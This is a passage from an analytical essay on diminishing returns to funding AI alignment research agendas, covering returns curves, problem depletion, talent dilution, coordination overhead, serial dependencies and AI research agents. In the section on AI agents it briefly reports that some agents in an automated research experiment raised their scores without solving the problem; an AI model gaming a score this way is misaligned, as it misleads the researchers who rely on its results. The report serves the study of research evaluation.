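Modern evidence is similarly mixed. In *Part 4* of the same series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug approvals among several cases that fit the logarithm. Writing for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce this fall if cumulative research spending had grown about a hundredfold over the same period.

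But the decline stopped around 2010 and the number then rose modestly, which can't happen under a purely logarithmic model while spending continues. The rise may be partly because companies turned to rarer diseases. Each new drug then had fewer eligible patients, so the value of a typical drug may have fallen even as the count rose.

Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues more informally that we should, by default, expect exponentially growing effort to produce constant progress. Suppose ten early psychologists produced ten textbook-worthy insights in one generation. At that rate, today's roughly 100,000 experimental psychologists would produce 100,000 such insights in the next generation, which nobody expects.

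This is a good argument against linear returns, but it doesn't show that they are logarithmic. If the number of insights rose with the square root of the number of psychologists, we would expect about 1,000 insights per generation, which is much harder to rule out.

### Other shapes the curve can take

The many-problems model gives other curves if we drop the assumption that difficulty and benefit are unrelated. Suppose a problem 100 times as hard is typically worth 10 times as much. If researchers still start with the easiest problems, total value grows as the square root of spending. This is a power law, V = axᵇ with b between 0 and 1, and its returns fall more slowly than a logarithm's. If the harder problems are worth less than the easy ones, total value approaches a ceiling.

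In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) reaches the same three shapes from a different starting point. He treats ideas as random draws of varying quality and assumes that people use only the best one so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. The size of the improvement depends on how common excellent ideas are.

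To find the typical record z, set the chance that a single draw exceeds z equal to 1/K:

- If that chance is e^(−θz), so that excellent ideas become rare quickly, then z = (ln K)/θ and returns are logarithmic.
- If it is z^(−β), so that a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, then z = K^(1/β) and returns follow a power law.
- If quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance is 1 − z, so z = 1 − 1/K and returns approach a ceiling.

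Jones's main result complicates the first case. If researchers can combine N ingredients freely, they have 2ᴺ combinations to choose from. The best idea improves with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to N, so each new ingredient improves it by the same amount. For a research agenda, returns might fall slowly if each new technique works with all the earlier ones and testing the combinations is cheap. They would fall much faster if every combination needed its own expensive experiment.

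Some agendas have increasing returns at first, for example because a team needs equipment and experience before it can produce anything useful. That gives an S-shaped curve, which becomes steeper and then flattens. The table compares the shapes. In the ceiling and S-shaped rows, M is the most the agenda can yield, and h is the spending at which an S-shaped agenda has yielded half of M.

| Curve | Formula for total value | Effect on marginal value when spending doubles from x to 2x | Marginal value at zero spending |
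|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | a ln x | Halves | Infinite |
| Power law | axᵇ, with b between 0 and 1 | Multiplied by 2^(b−1), which is 0.71 for a square root | Infinite |
| Ceiling | M(1 − e^(−x/s)) | Multiplied by e^(−x/s): 0.90 at x = 0.1s, 0.37 at x = s, 0.05 at x = 3s | M/s |
| S-shaped | Mx²/(x² + h²) | Nearly doubles when x is small, falls to 0.32 of its level at x = h, and to about an eighth when x is large | Zero |

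The differences between these curves soon become large. Suppose the next million dollars is worth 1 unit when an agenda has $10 million. At $80 million, it is worth 0.35 units on a square-root curve, 0.125 on a logarithmic one, and less than 0.001 on a ceiling curve with s equal to $10 million. A funder who knows only that returns diminish can't tell whether the agenda is still a reasonable use of money at $80 million.

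Funders sometimes choose a different curve when they have better information. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's marginal value as proportional to x^(−0.375). This is a power law with b = 0.625, so doubling spending reduces marginal value by only 23 percent.

If a funder supports every grant opportunity above some threshold of cost-effectiveness, halving that threshold lets it spend twice as much under logarithmic returns, but more than six times as much under the GiveWell curve. The GiveWell curve mostly describes global health, where a programme can often expand by repeating itself in new places. Research can't expand by repeating the same discovery, so the returns to a research agenda may well fall faster.

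### Agendas with no funding

A pure logarithm, like a square root, is infinitely steep at zero. If V = a ln x, marginal value is a/x, so to a funder deciding whether to start a new agenda, the first dollar appears to be worth more than any later dollar in any agenda.

Suppose agenda A returns 1,000 ln x and agenda B returns ln x. B is a thousand times less productive, but a funder who follows the formula will still give it $1,000 for every $1 million that goes to A. If B were a million times less productive, its share would be smaller but still above zero. Assuming logarithmic returns therefore implies that every agenda on the list should get some funding, however poor it is. Anyone who cites logarithmic returns as evidence for funding many agendas is partly assuming that conclusion.

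The one-problem model doesn't support the conclusion. Its formula starts at L, the lowest plausible difficulty, below which the chance of success is zero. The infinite slope appears only if we extend the curve to amounts of money too small to solve the problem.

A simple repair is to use

V(x) = a ln(1 + x/s), with marginal value V′(x) = a/(s + x).

This curve starts at zero value with a finite slope of a/s. When x is much smaller than s, returns are almost linear. When x is much larger, each doubling of x adds nearly the same amount of value, as before. Marginal value falls to half its starting level when spending reaches s. In the easiest-first example with 100 problems, s was 20 units.

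Now the best split can give B nothing. Suppose s is $10 million for both agendas, and a is 10 for A and 2 for B. The first million is worth about 1 unit in A and 0.2 in B. A's marginal value doesn't fall to 0.2 until it has $40 million, so a funder with less than that should give everything to A. Under the pure logarithm, B would receive a sixth of any budget, however small.

The repair requires an estimate of s, and the answer can be sensitive to it. If s were $1 million for B instead of $10 million, B's first dollars would be worth about 2 units per million, twice as much as A's. Since ln(1 + x/s) equals ln(s + x) − ln s, s can be seen as earlier work from elsewhere that the agenda can use. An agenda that can use methods and software from a mature field effectively starts partway along a logarithmic curve, so its first dollar is less valuable than a budget of zero suggests.

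### Where the logarithm breaks down

Even with this repair, the logarithm is least reliable near the start of a field. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part that costs 1,000 units. Suppose the unknown part could cost anything from 1 unit to a million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The first 1,000 units of spending can't finish the project. Spending 2,000 gives a 50 percent chance of finishing it, and doubling that to 4,000 adds only 8 percentage points.

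At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference to whether billions of people received one. This was predictable, because people can estimate the costs of testing, manufacturing and distribution. The logarithm is a reasonable guess for someone who knows very little about a problem, but it should be replaced when we know something specific, such as the smallest team or the least computing power that an experiment needs.

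The logarithmic model can also fail near the end of a field. If the field runs out of problems, as in the parallel-work example, marginal value drops to zero at once. Returns can also jump if a problem has a slow but dependable solution. If we know a method that will certainly work for 100,000 units, and are only hoping for a cheaper one, returns may look logarithmic until spending reaches 100,000. With the same range of 1 to a million for the cheaper method, the chance that it would cost more than 100,000 is one in six, so the jump at 100,000 accounts for a sixth of the total probability of success.

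The many-problems model fails at any stage if one discovery is worth more than everything else in the field together. The actual returns curve is then mostly a single jump, and the smaller results are little help in predicting when it will come. Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the one-problem model in such cases, or combining the two.

Alignment agendas probably differ in how their value accumulates. An agenda that fixes many separate faults in training can make gradual progress, but one that seeks a general method for detecting deception may owe nearly all its value to whether the method eventually works. The second kind of agenda can have a high marginal value after a few years of disappointing results, or a low one after a few years of steady minor results.

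## Why returns fall inside one agenda

The next dollar spent on a research agenda can achieve less than the last for at least three reasons. Researchers solve the easier problems first (problem depletion). Later recruits tend to be less suited to the work (talent dilution). Bigger groups lose more time to communication and duplicated work (coordination overhead). All three make returns diminish, so a funder can't tell them apart by looking at the returns curve alone, but they call for different responses.

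### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation often describe it with the equation

progress = δ · L^λ · A^φ.

Progress is the knowledge that a year's research adds, L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge they start with, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how progress changes with the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. A λ below 1 means they get in each other's way, mostly by duplicating work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, uses a λ of 0.75. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the year's progress by 68 percent, and one more researcher adds three quarters as much as the average researcher contributes. Davidson knows of no data that settles the value and thinks anything from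 0.4 to 1 could be right. At 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 32 percent.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, compare a positive φ to standing on the shoulders of giants, since each discovery makes the next one easier, and a negative φ to fishing out a pond, since each discovery makes the next one harder. Both effects can occur at once, and φ is the net result. Works in Progress' *scientific slowdown is not inevitable* compares this to oil drilling, where companies have to drill deeper as the easy deposits run out but also have better drills.

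Since λ applies to this year's workforce, an agenda can reduce duplication by growing more slowly. Slower growth doesn't help with depletion, because φ applies to everything researchers have found so far.

If λ is 1 and φ is constant, knowledge grows roughly as total effort to date raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Returns are linear if φ is zero. Davidson estimates φ at −1.4, which gives a power of 0.42, so doubling total effort to date raises knowledge by about a third. This is one of the power laws from the previous section.

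Dilution has no exponent of its own but enters through L, the research workforce. If later recruits are less productive, measuring L by headcount overstates the effective workforce.

### Problem depletion

Researchers can usually tell roughly which open problems are likely to yield the most for the least work, and they start with those. The next team has to choose from the problems that remain, so the same grant funds work with a smaller or less likely result.

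The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

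The leading example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took 18 times as much research by the end of the period. The factor depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8 on the most conservative measure and 347 for Intel alone.

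They found similar declines in farming, medicine and company data, with a few exceptions. The last column of the table gives the φ that their estimates imply if λ is 1. Two figures appear where they used two measures of research spending.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
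| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | −6.2 or −3.5 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Sales of US companies | Three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

φ is positive for Moore's law even though research productivity fell quickly. Both can be true because Bloom and colleagues measured progress as percentage growth in chip density. Density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so there was no depletion if progress is measured in transistors: each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many to a chip as a researcher in 1971 did.

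Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, says the main disagreement about the study by Bloom and colleagues is whether a constant absolute gain counts as diminishing returns. In a simplified example, constant research on corn raises yields by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That gain is a smaller share of a larger yield, so the growth rate falls from 1.5 to 1 percent as yields rise. Bloom and colleagues count this as ideas getting harder to find, while their critics see constant returns. The table's corn figures are worse than this example, because a negative φ means absolute gains per researcher also fell.

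Progress in alignment has no natural unit, so whether returns appear to fall can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose one project raises the share of deceptive answers that a monitor catches from 80 to 90 percent, and the next raises it from 90 to 95. The second improvement is half as large if we count catches, but both projects halve the number of misses.

Another objection is that new problems keep arising. Guzey and Rischel, as Clancy reports, argue that progress mostly comes from new kinds of technology, as when people invented cars instead of breeding ever faster horses. Bloom and colleagues reply that the figures for the whole economy already include new industries, and that since the 1930s research effort across the economy has risen 23-fold while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They also measured medical progress by years of life saved, which covers successive kinds of treatment,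 and again found a decline. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the economy's productivity can change for reasons unrelated to research.

A funder who accepts the objection still has reason to spread money. If progress comes from opening new areas, it makes sense to leave an old agenda for a new one. The objection favours staying only if the new problems open within the same agenda and are about as rewarding as the old ones. This happened in two categories of cancer research, where productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell.

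A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes the decline itself. It tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had increased, while firms' growth had declined after controlling for their patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can file more of them without inventing more. Still, the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, so discoveries may be as easy to make and as useful as ever, and growth may have slowed for other reasons.

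Returns can also fall much faster on some questions than on others. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros 2012) compared the accuracy of German weather forecasts with the growth of computing power, which doubled about every 18 months. The error in one-day forecasts halved roughly every 10 years, and the error in seven-day forecasts roughly every 40. At those rates, halving the one-day error takes about 100 times as much computing power, and halving the seven-day error about 100 million times as much. These figures understate the computing power needed, since better models and data also contributed to the gains.

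The clearest sign that an agenda is being depleted is that its established researchers produce less valuable results with the same time and tools as before. Such a drop can't be due to newcomers, or to crowding if the researchers still work in the same small groups. Better tools or an idea that opens new problems can relieve depletion. Without either, the remedy is to work on something else.

A steep fall in research productivity isn't always a reason to move funding elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because spending there grew so fast, and that companies kept spending because better chips were worth the rising cost.

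### Talent dilution

Suppose five people who all earn the same salary could work on either agenda A or agenda B. They are hired for A in order of how productive they would be there, starting with the most productive.

| Order of hiring | Yearly output in A | Yearly output in B | Net gain from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 | 0 |
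| Fifth | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The fifth hire raises A's output from 29 to 33 units, so A's managers see an improvement. But B loses 5 units, so the combined output of the two agendas falls by 1. A's average output per person is still 6.6 units, well above the 4 that the fifth person adds. If that person would otherwise have left alignment, B loses nothing and the field gains 4 units.

The example assumes that A can tell who is best, and there is some evidence that research employers can. *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that past citations predict future citations and prizes in several sciences, and that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict success in mathematics. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* finds that the rankings made by MIT's economics admissions committee strongly predict applicants' later research success. But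 an agenda may attract better people once it has had some success, which would make later recruits stronger than earlier ones.

Ekerdt and Wu provide the best evidence of dilution on a large scale. The share of American workers employed in research tripled after the 1960s, and they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. By these figures, three times as many researchers, relative to the workforce, supplied only about one and a half times as much ability.

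Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from earnings rather than measuring it directly, partly by comparing people who left research with people who stayed. The leavers had earned less, which suggests that those on the edge of the profession are less able than the average researcher. The main cause of the decline in average ability was the expansion of college education. They also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially after the government expanded enrolment.

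Some of the apparent depletion may be dilution, a fall in the average ability of researchers. Bloom and colleagues expected wages to correct for this, since less able researchers earn less and so count for less in their measure. But they concede that the correction is imperfect if less talented people now attend college, which is close to what Ekerdt and Wu found.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that extra researchers still added to total progress. Their estimates therefore don't support the extreme version of diminishing returns described on Slate Star Codex, in which five inspired geniuses and five careerists make exactly as much progress as five geniuses and 500,000 careerists.

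When dilution lowers an agenda's returns, newcomers do weaker work than earlier recruits did at the same stage, while established researchers are as productive as ever. Returns should stop falling when the agenda stops growing, so Ekerdt and Wu call this kind of diminishing returns transitional.

Training can also improve the later cohorts. The study of MIT's applicants found that graduates of different PhD programmes differed greatly in research output even after controlling for the admissions committee's rankings, so where people train seems to matter as well as who they are. But this evidence comes from elite economics departments, and alignment mentoring is often much shorter than a PhD.

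Mentoring takes time from the people whose time is most valuable. Suppose a senior researcher who produces 10 units a year spends a fifth of the year supervising the fifth recruit in the table, and so produces 2 fewer units. If the recruit's output rises from 4 to 7, the agenda has a net gain of 1 unit this year and more later if the skills last. But supervising five such recruits would leave the senior researcher no time for research, so the supply of mentors limits how fast the agenda can grow.

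### Coordination overhead

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. A group five times as large therefore has about 27 times as many possible two-person conversations.

The software engineer Fred Brooks drew on this arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to argue that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Training newcomers takes existing staff away from their work, managers have to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks offered the law as a deliberate oversimplification, and it applies best to short projects that are already under way. A research agenda that lasts for years has longer to make up the time spent on training.

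We can see the effect in a simple model. Suppose each member of a team spends 1 percent of the year keeping up with each other member. A team of n people then does

n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1))

person-years of research. Ten people do 9.1 person-years and fifty do 25.5. The fifty-first person adds nothing, and each one after that reduces the total.

Few agendas are organised this badly. If the fifty people form five teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, the number of pairs who talk to each other falls from 1,225 to 235, and the group does 45.3 person-years of research. Having every pair talk is the worst case, and good management can avoid most of the lost research time.

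Separate teams are more likely to duplicate each other's work. Suppose an agenda has 20 equally promising experiments and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others chose. Ten teams cover about 8 different experiments on average, and twenty teams cover about 13. Doubling the number of teams raises progress by 60 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. If the teams shared a list of who was doing what, twenty teams could cover all 20 experiments. They might still want to repeat a few, since replication catches errors.

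Gros overlooked duplication when he concluded that funders should generally support many small projects instead of a few large ones. If returns to each project diminish, splitting the money yields more in total only if the projects produce different results, because ten small projects that make the same discovery are worth little more than one.

There is little direct evidence on λ. Bloom and colleagues find no consensus on its value, and note that one economist considered values above 1 because researchers can help each other. They expect duplication and shortages of talent to matter more if funders double research within a year than if they increase it gradually.

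Overhead is the likely cause of falling returns if people get less done after joining a larger group, or if several teams publish nearly the same result at about the same time. Smaller teams, shared code, early announcements of planned work and a few good research managers can all help.

### Whether leading researchers stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that each new researcher with a strong vision pursues a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano gain little from each other's programmes, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them. Assistants and operational support might about double one such leader's speed. Soares had tried several ways to get leaders to work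 in the same direction, without success.

To show why this is worrying, Soares imagined that every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. Adding leaders then wouldn't produce a solution any sooner.

Critics answered that how long each approach will take is uncertain, so trying more of them makes an early success more likely. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success every year until it succeeds. With n independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is 30/n years. Four leaders who ignore each other would then finish as quickly, on average, as four whose work adds up perfectly.

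Both sides may be partly right. If every approach takes a minimum of 10 years plus a random period averaging 20, the first success comes after an average of 15 years with four leaders and 10.5 years with forty. Soares accepted that extra people help somewhat, because real paths differ in length, but doubted that they help in proportion to their numbers.

Other critics questioned the explanation. Good researchers aren't necessarily good managers, so a few failed attempts to combine their work don't prove it can't be done. Academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work, whereas the alignment community may reward people for inventing their own approach. Leaders can also help each other indirectly, since a newcomer who reads about earlier failures can choose a better direction.

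Soares based the claim on personal experience with a few people, and it concerns leaders of different agendas more than recruits to the same one. Still, if helpers can at most double a leader's speed, returns within that agenda soon approach a ceiling, and the next grant should go to a different leader. If the obstacle is poor management or bad incentives, fixing that may be cheaper.

### How AI research agents change the causes

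AI agents can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

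Agents make hard problems cheaper to solve, which offsets depletion for a while. Suppose an agenda with logarithmic returns has already received $50 million, and agents make each new dollar go ten times as far. The next dollar is then worth ten times as much as it would be without agents. After another $50 million, the marginal dollar is worth about 1.8 times as much as it would be after the same spending without agents, because they have worked through the easier problems faster. Agents may also deplete some agendas faster than others. The agents in this experiment had a score to improve, and problems without a clear score could remain as hard as before.

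Adding AI agents to an agenda does little to dilute its talent, since the hundredth copy of a model is as able as the first. Adding humans to supervise the agents can still dilute it.

Duplication may get worse, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents that chose their own directions with a team of nine that were each assigned a different starting direction. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, even though they could read each other's findings. The directed team improved faster and reached a higher final score. The comparison covered only one team of each kind on one problem, but it suggests that assigning directions is an easy way to raise λ.

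Agents also create more work for whoever checks the results. Some agents in the experiment found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and one of the agents' best methods produced no clear improvement when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* similarly predicts that judging quality and directing attention may become the scarce activities in academic research. If an agenda has ten people who can each check 20 results a year, it can produce at most 200 checked results a year, however many agents it runs.

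EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises the same issue for the economy. If growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, a large supply of AI researchers is the obvious answer. But if Fort and colleagues are right, research still contributes to growth about as much as it did, and something else is holding firms back. More researchers would still help, but they wouldn't remove that obstacle.

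### Moving money or fixing the bottleneck

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares falling research productivity to a car that is losing speed. The road may have become rougher or the engine may need repair, and the driver has to check which. A funder whose grants are achieving less also has to find the cause.

Suppose the next $6 million would yield 2 units per million in agenda A and 3 in agenda B, for a total of 12 units from A or 18 from B. Suppose also that A's returns are low because its recruits lack supervisors, and that spending $1 million on mentoring would raise the yield of the other $5 million to 4 units per million. A would then produce 20 units and be the better choice. If A's returns are low because the good problems are gone, the mentoring would achieve little, and A would produce only about 10 units.

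Depletion is therefore the strongest reason to move money to another agenda. If returns are falling because of a shortage of mentors or poor coordination, the funder should first compare the cost of fixing the problem with the value of funding another agenda. Moving the money may still be right, for example if agenda A's senior researchers don't want to supervise anyone or the fix would take too long. But the other agenda may have the same shortage if both depend on the same few mentors.

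## Work that must be done in sequence

Some research steps, called serial dependencies, can't begin until earlier ones are finished, however many people are available. For example, a team that wants a training method to remove deceptive behaviour has to train a model with the method, test it, and work out why it still deceives before designing the next version. A team twice the size still couldn't test the model before training it.

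Serial dependency limits how much money an agenda can use in a year, but it doesn't make the agenda less valuable. Suppose an agenda consists of five rounds like the one above. Each takes a year and costs $4 million, and the result is worth 100 units once the fifth round is finished. Spending more than $4 million in the first year achieves nothing extra, because round two can't start yet. But the $4 million for round two will be worth as much in the second year. Waiting a year wouldn't help an agenda that had run out of good problems.

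### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for this limit comes from computing. According to *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, Gene Amdahl presented it at a 1967 conference, in a very short paper on whether large computers should rely on a single processor. If a share S of a job is serial and N workers divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (S + (1 − S)/N).

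Electric (2026), a software company that applies the law to AI agents, stresses that the speed-up approaches 1/S as N grows but never exceeds it. The table assumes a job of 100 person-years, 10 percent of it serial, with everyone drawing a salary until the job is done.

| Workers | Speed-up | Years to finish | Person-years of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 19 | 190 |
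| 100 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10,090 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | No limit |

The second worker adds 0.82 to the speed-up, the eleventh 0.24 and the hundred-and-first less than 0.01. In a large team, doubling the number of workers cuts the gain from adding one more to about a quarter, whereas under logarithmic returns the gain would only halve.

Most of the extra salary pays people to wait while one colleague does the work that must be done in sequence. If they can work on another agenda in the meantime, that salary is no longer wasted, which is itself a reason to spread people across agendas.

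*Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) compares Amdahl's law with a more optimistic one from the computer scientist John Gustafson. Amdahl asked how soon a fixed job could be finished, while Gustafson asked how much work could be done in a fixed time. If serial work takes a tenth of the period and 100 people work in parallel for the rest, they do 90.1 times as much as one person would in the same period.

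Which law fits an agenda depends on what its results are for. An agenda that tests many models for many kinds of misbehaviour can usefully expand to cover more of both. Widening doesn't help an agenda whose value depends on reaching the last step of a chain, so Amdahl's limit applies to it in full.

### Soares's model and the deadline

Soares, who doubts that leading alignment researchers can usefully combine their efforts, used a toy model in 2022 to argue that alignment research is limited more by time than by labour. In the model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and extra people can't shorten a chain because its steps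 must be done in sequence.

The four chains can run at the same time, so the job takes at least 25 years. It needs only 40 people, four for the chains and 36 for everything else, because each of the 36 can finish five pieces in that time. Adding more people would not shorten the job. Soares expects many people to do the parallel work badly, and thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic than 180 over five. At that rate the parallel work would occupy 720 people for 25 years, but the chains would still determine how long the job takes.

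A tenth of the work is serial here too, but the greatest possible speed-up is 40-fold rather than 10-fold because the chains can run at the same time. The length of the longest chain therefore matters more than the share of the work that is serial.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves the chains one year to spare. Anything that brings AGI forward by two years then makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares was answering researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more.

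The model also implies that a funder should pay for the chains first. They have to start within a year, while the parallel work could wait until year 21 if 180 competent people were available to do it. If AGI is only 20 years away, no grant can get the plan finished in time, and the money should go to something that doesn't need the chains.

Soares argues that work close to the behaviour of present systems can largely be done in parallel, because many people can observe a model at once, while theory must largely be done in sequence. Soares's examples of theory are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which in this view needed someone to go away and rethink the concepts for years. Sometimes a field may have to wait for a new generation that learns the flawed concepts while young enough to replace them. Interpretability research may involve both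 kinds of work, since finding the right way to describe a network could take a long chain of attempts, but many people could then apply it to thousands of cases at once.

Paul Christiano has doubted that safety research is especially hard to parallelise compared with other research. Soares's model assumes that alignment requires long chains of sequential work, but doesn't address whether building AGI does too. If AGI also depends on a long sequence of discoveries, extra parallel work on capabilities hardly changes its arrival date and so takes little time away from alignment.

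Other critics objected that the examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, where an unusual amount of the work must be done in sequence. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, they argued, as wartime crash programmes showed. Defenders replied that engineers need to know what they are building, and nobody can yet specify what a solution to alignment would consist of. Some critics also doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. If rough practical methods are good enough for each generation of AI, and that generation helps with the next, alignment does not have to wait 25 years for a theory.

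This last objection seems to weaken the argument most because, if correct, it eliminates the long chains rather than shortening them. But Soares considers 25 years fast for work of this kind, and nobody has measured the longest chain in any alignment agenda.

A chain also takes less time if whoever is working on it gets faster. Assistants can take over a researcher's chores, and a good tutor can answer in an hour a question that might take a week to look up. A thousand copies of an AI working at human speed would still need 25 years to finish a 25-year chain, but an AI that did the same reasoning ten times as fast would finish it in two and a half years.

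### Trammell's cap on research input

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) builds a limit of this kind into a model of technological progress. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers may produce the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

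The usual growth equation accounts for duplicated work but sets no limit on how fast research can progress. With a λ of 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

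Trammell instead proposes that effective research input equals the scarcer of raw input and "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. This replaces L in the growth equation with the smaller of L and P, where P is the number of researchers that present methods can keep usefully busy. If an agenda has 1,000 researchers and P is 200, another 1,000 researchers add nothing, but better methods that raise P to 300 increase effective input by half. A good simulator of the robot factory would raise P, since engineers could test many changes at once.

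The two things that keep P low are coordination and the serial depth of experiments. Some of the computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances shorten each one.

A laboratory can sometimes spend more money to avoid waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. If an experiment has three possible results, the laboratory can start the follow-up to all three before it knows which one will occur. Compressing five one-year rounds into a single year this way would take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments instead of five. At $4 million each, they would cost $484 million instead of $20 million. This works only if the laboratory can list the possible results in advance.

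Trammell's main interest is what happens after AI systems take over AI research, so that better AI supplies more researchers, who build better AI. There are three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input. Progress then accelerates as the usual models predict.
- It improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
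- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The two arguments may concern different bottlenecks, since automating a task ends the wait for a human to do it but doesn't let an experiment start before the earlier result it depends on.

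Trammell doesn't predict that the cap will bind, and thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. To find out, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The cap would be the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far it can move. The test has to separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of a problem to get harder as people make progress on it. A funder has to make the same distinction before deciding whether an agenda is depleted or merely has all the money it can use this year.

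### Which work large teams of AI agents have sped up

Large teams of agents have done well when they had a map of how the parts of the work depended on each other. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory of two of the platform's creators, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Prove2Me is a good example of parallelization technology because agents could use the tree to see which statements to try next.

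Two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first attempt. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that these agents had no Prove2Me and no researcher to direct them. But they had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first attempt, so the speedup wasn't due only to the larger team.

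According to the account, when the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The team removed this limit for the 1,000-agent run by giving each agent its own virtual machine. Agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database.

Both teams had a known proof to follow. A mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what computer-checked proof can now do.

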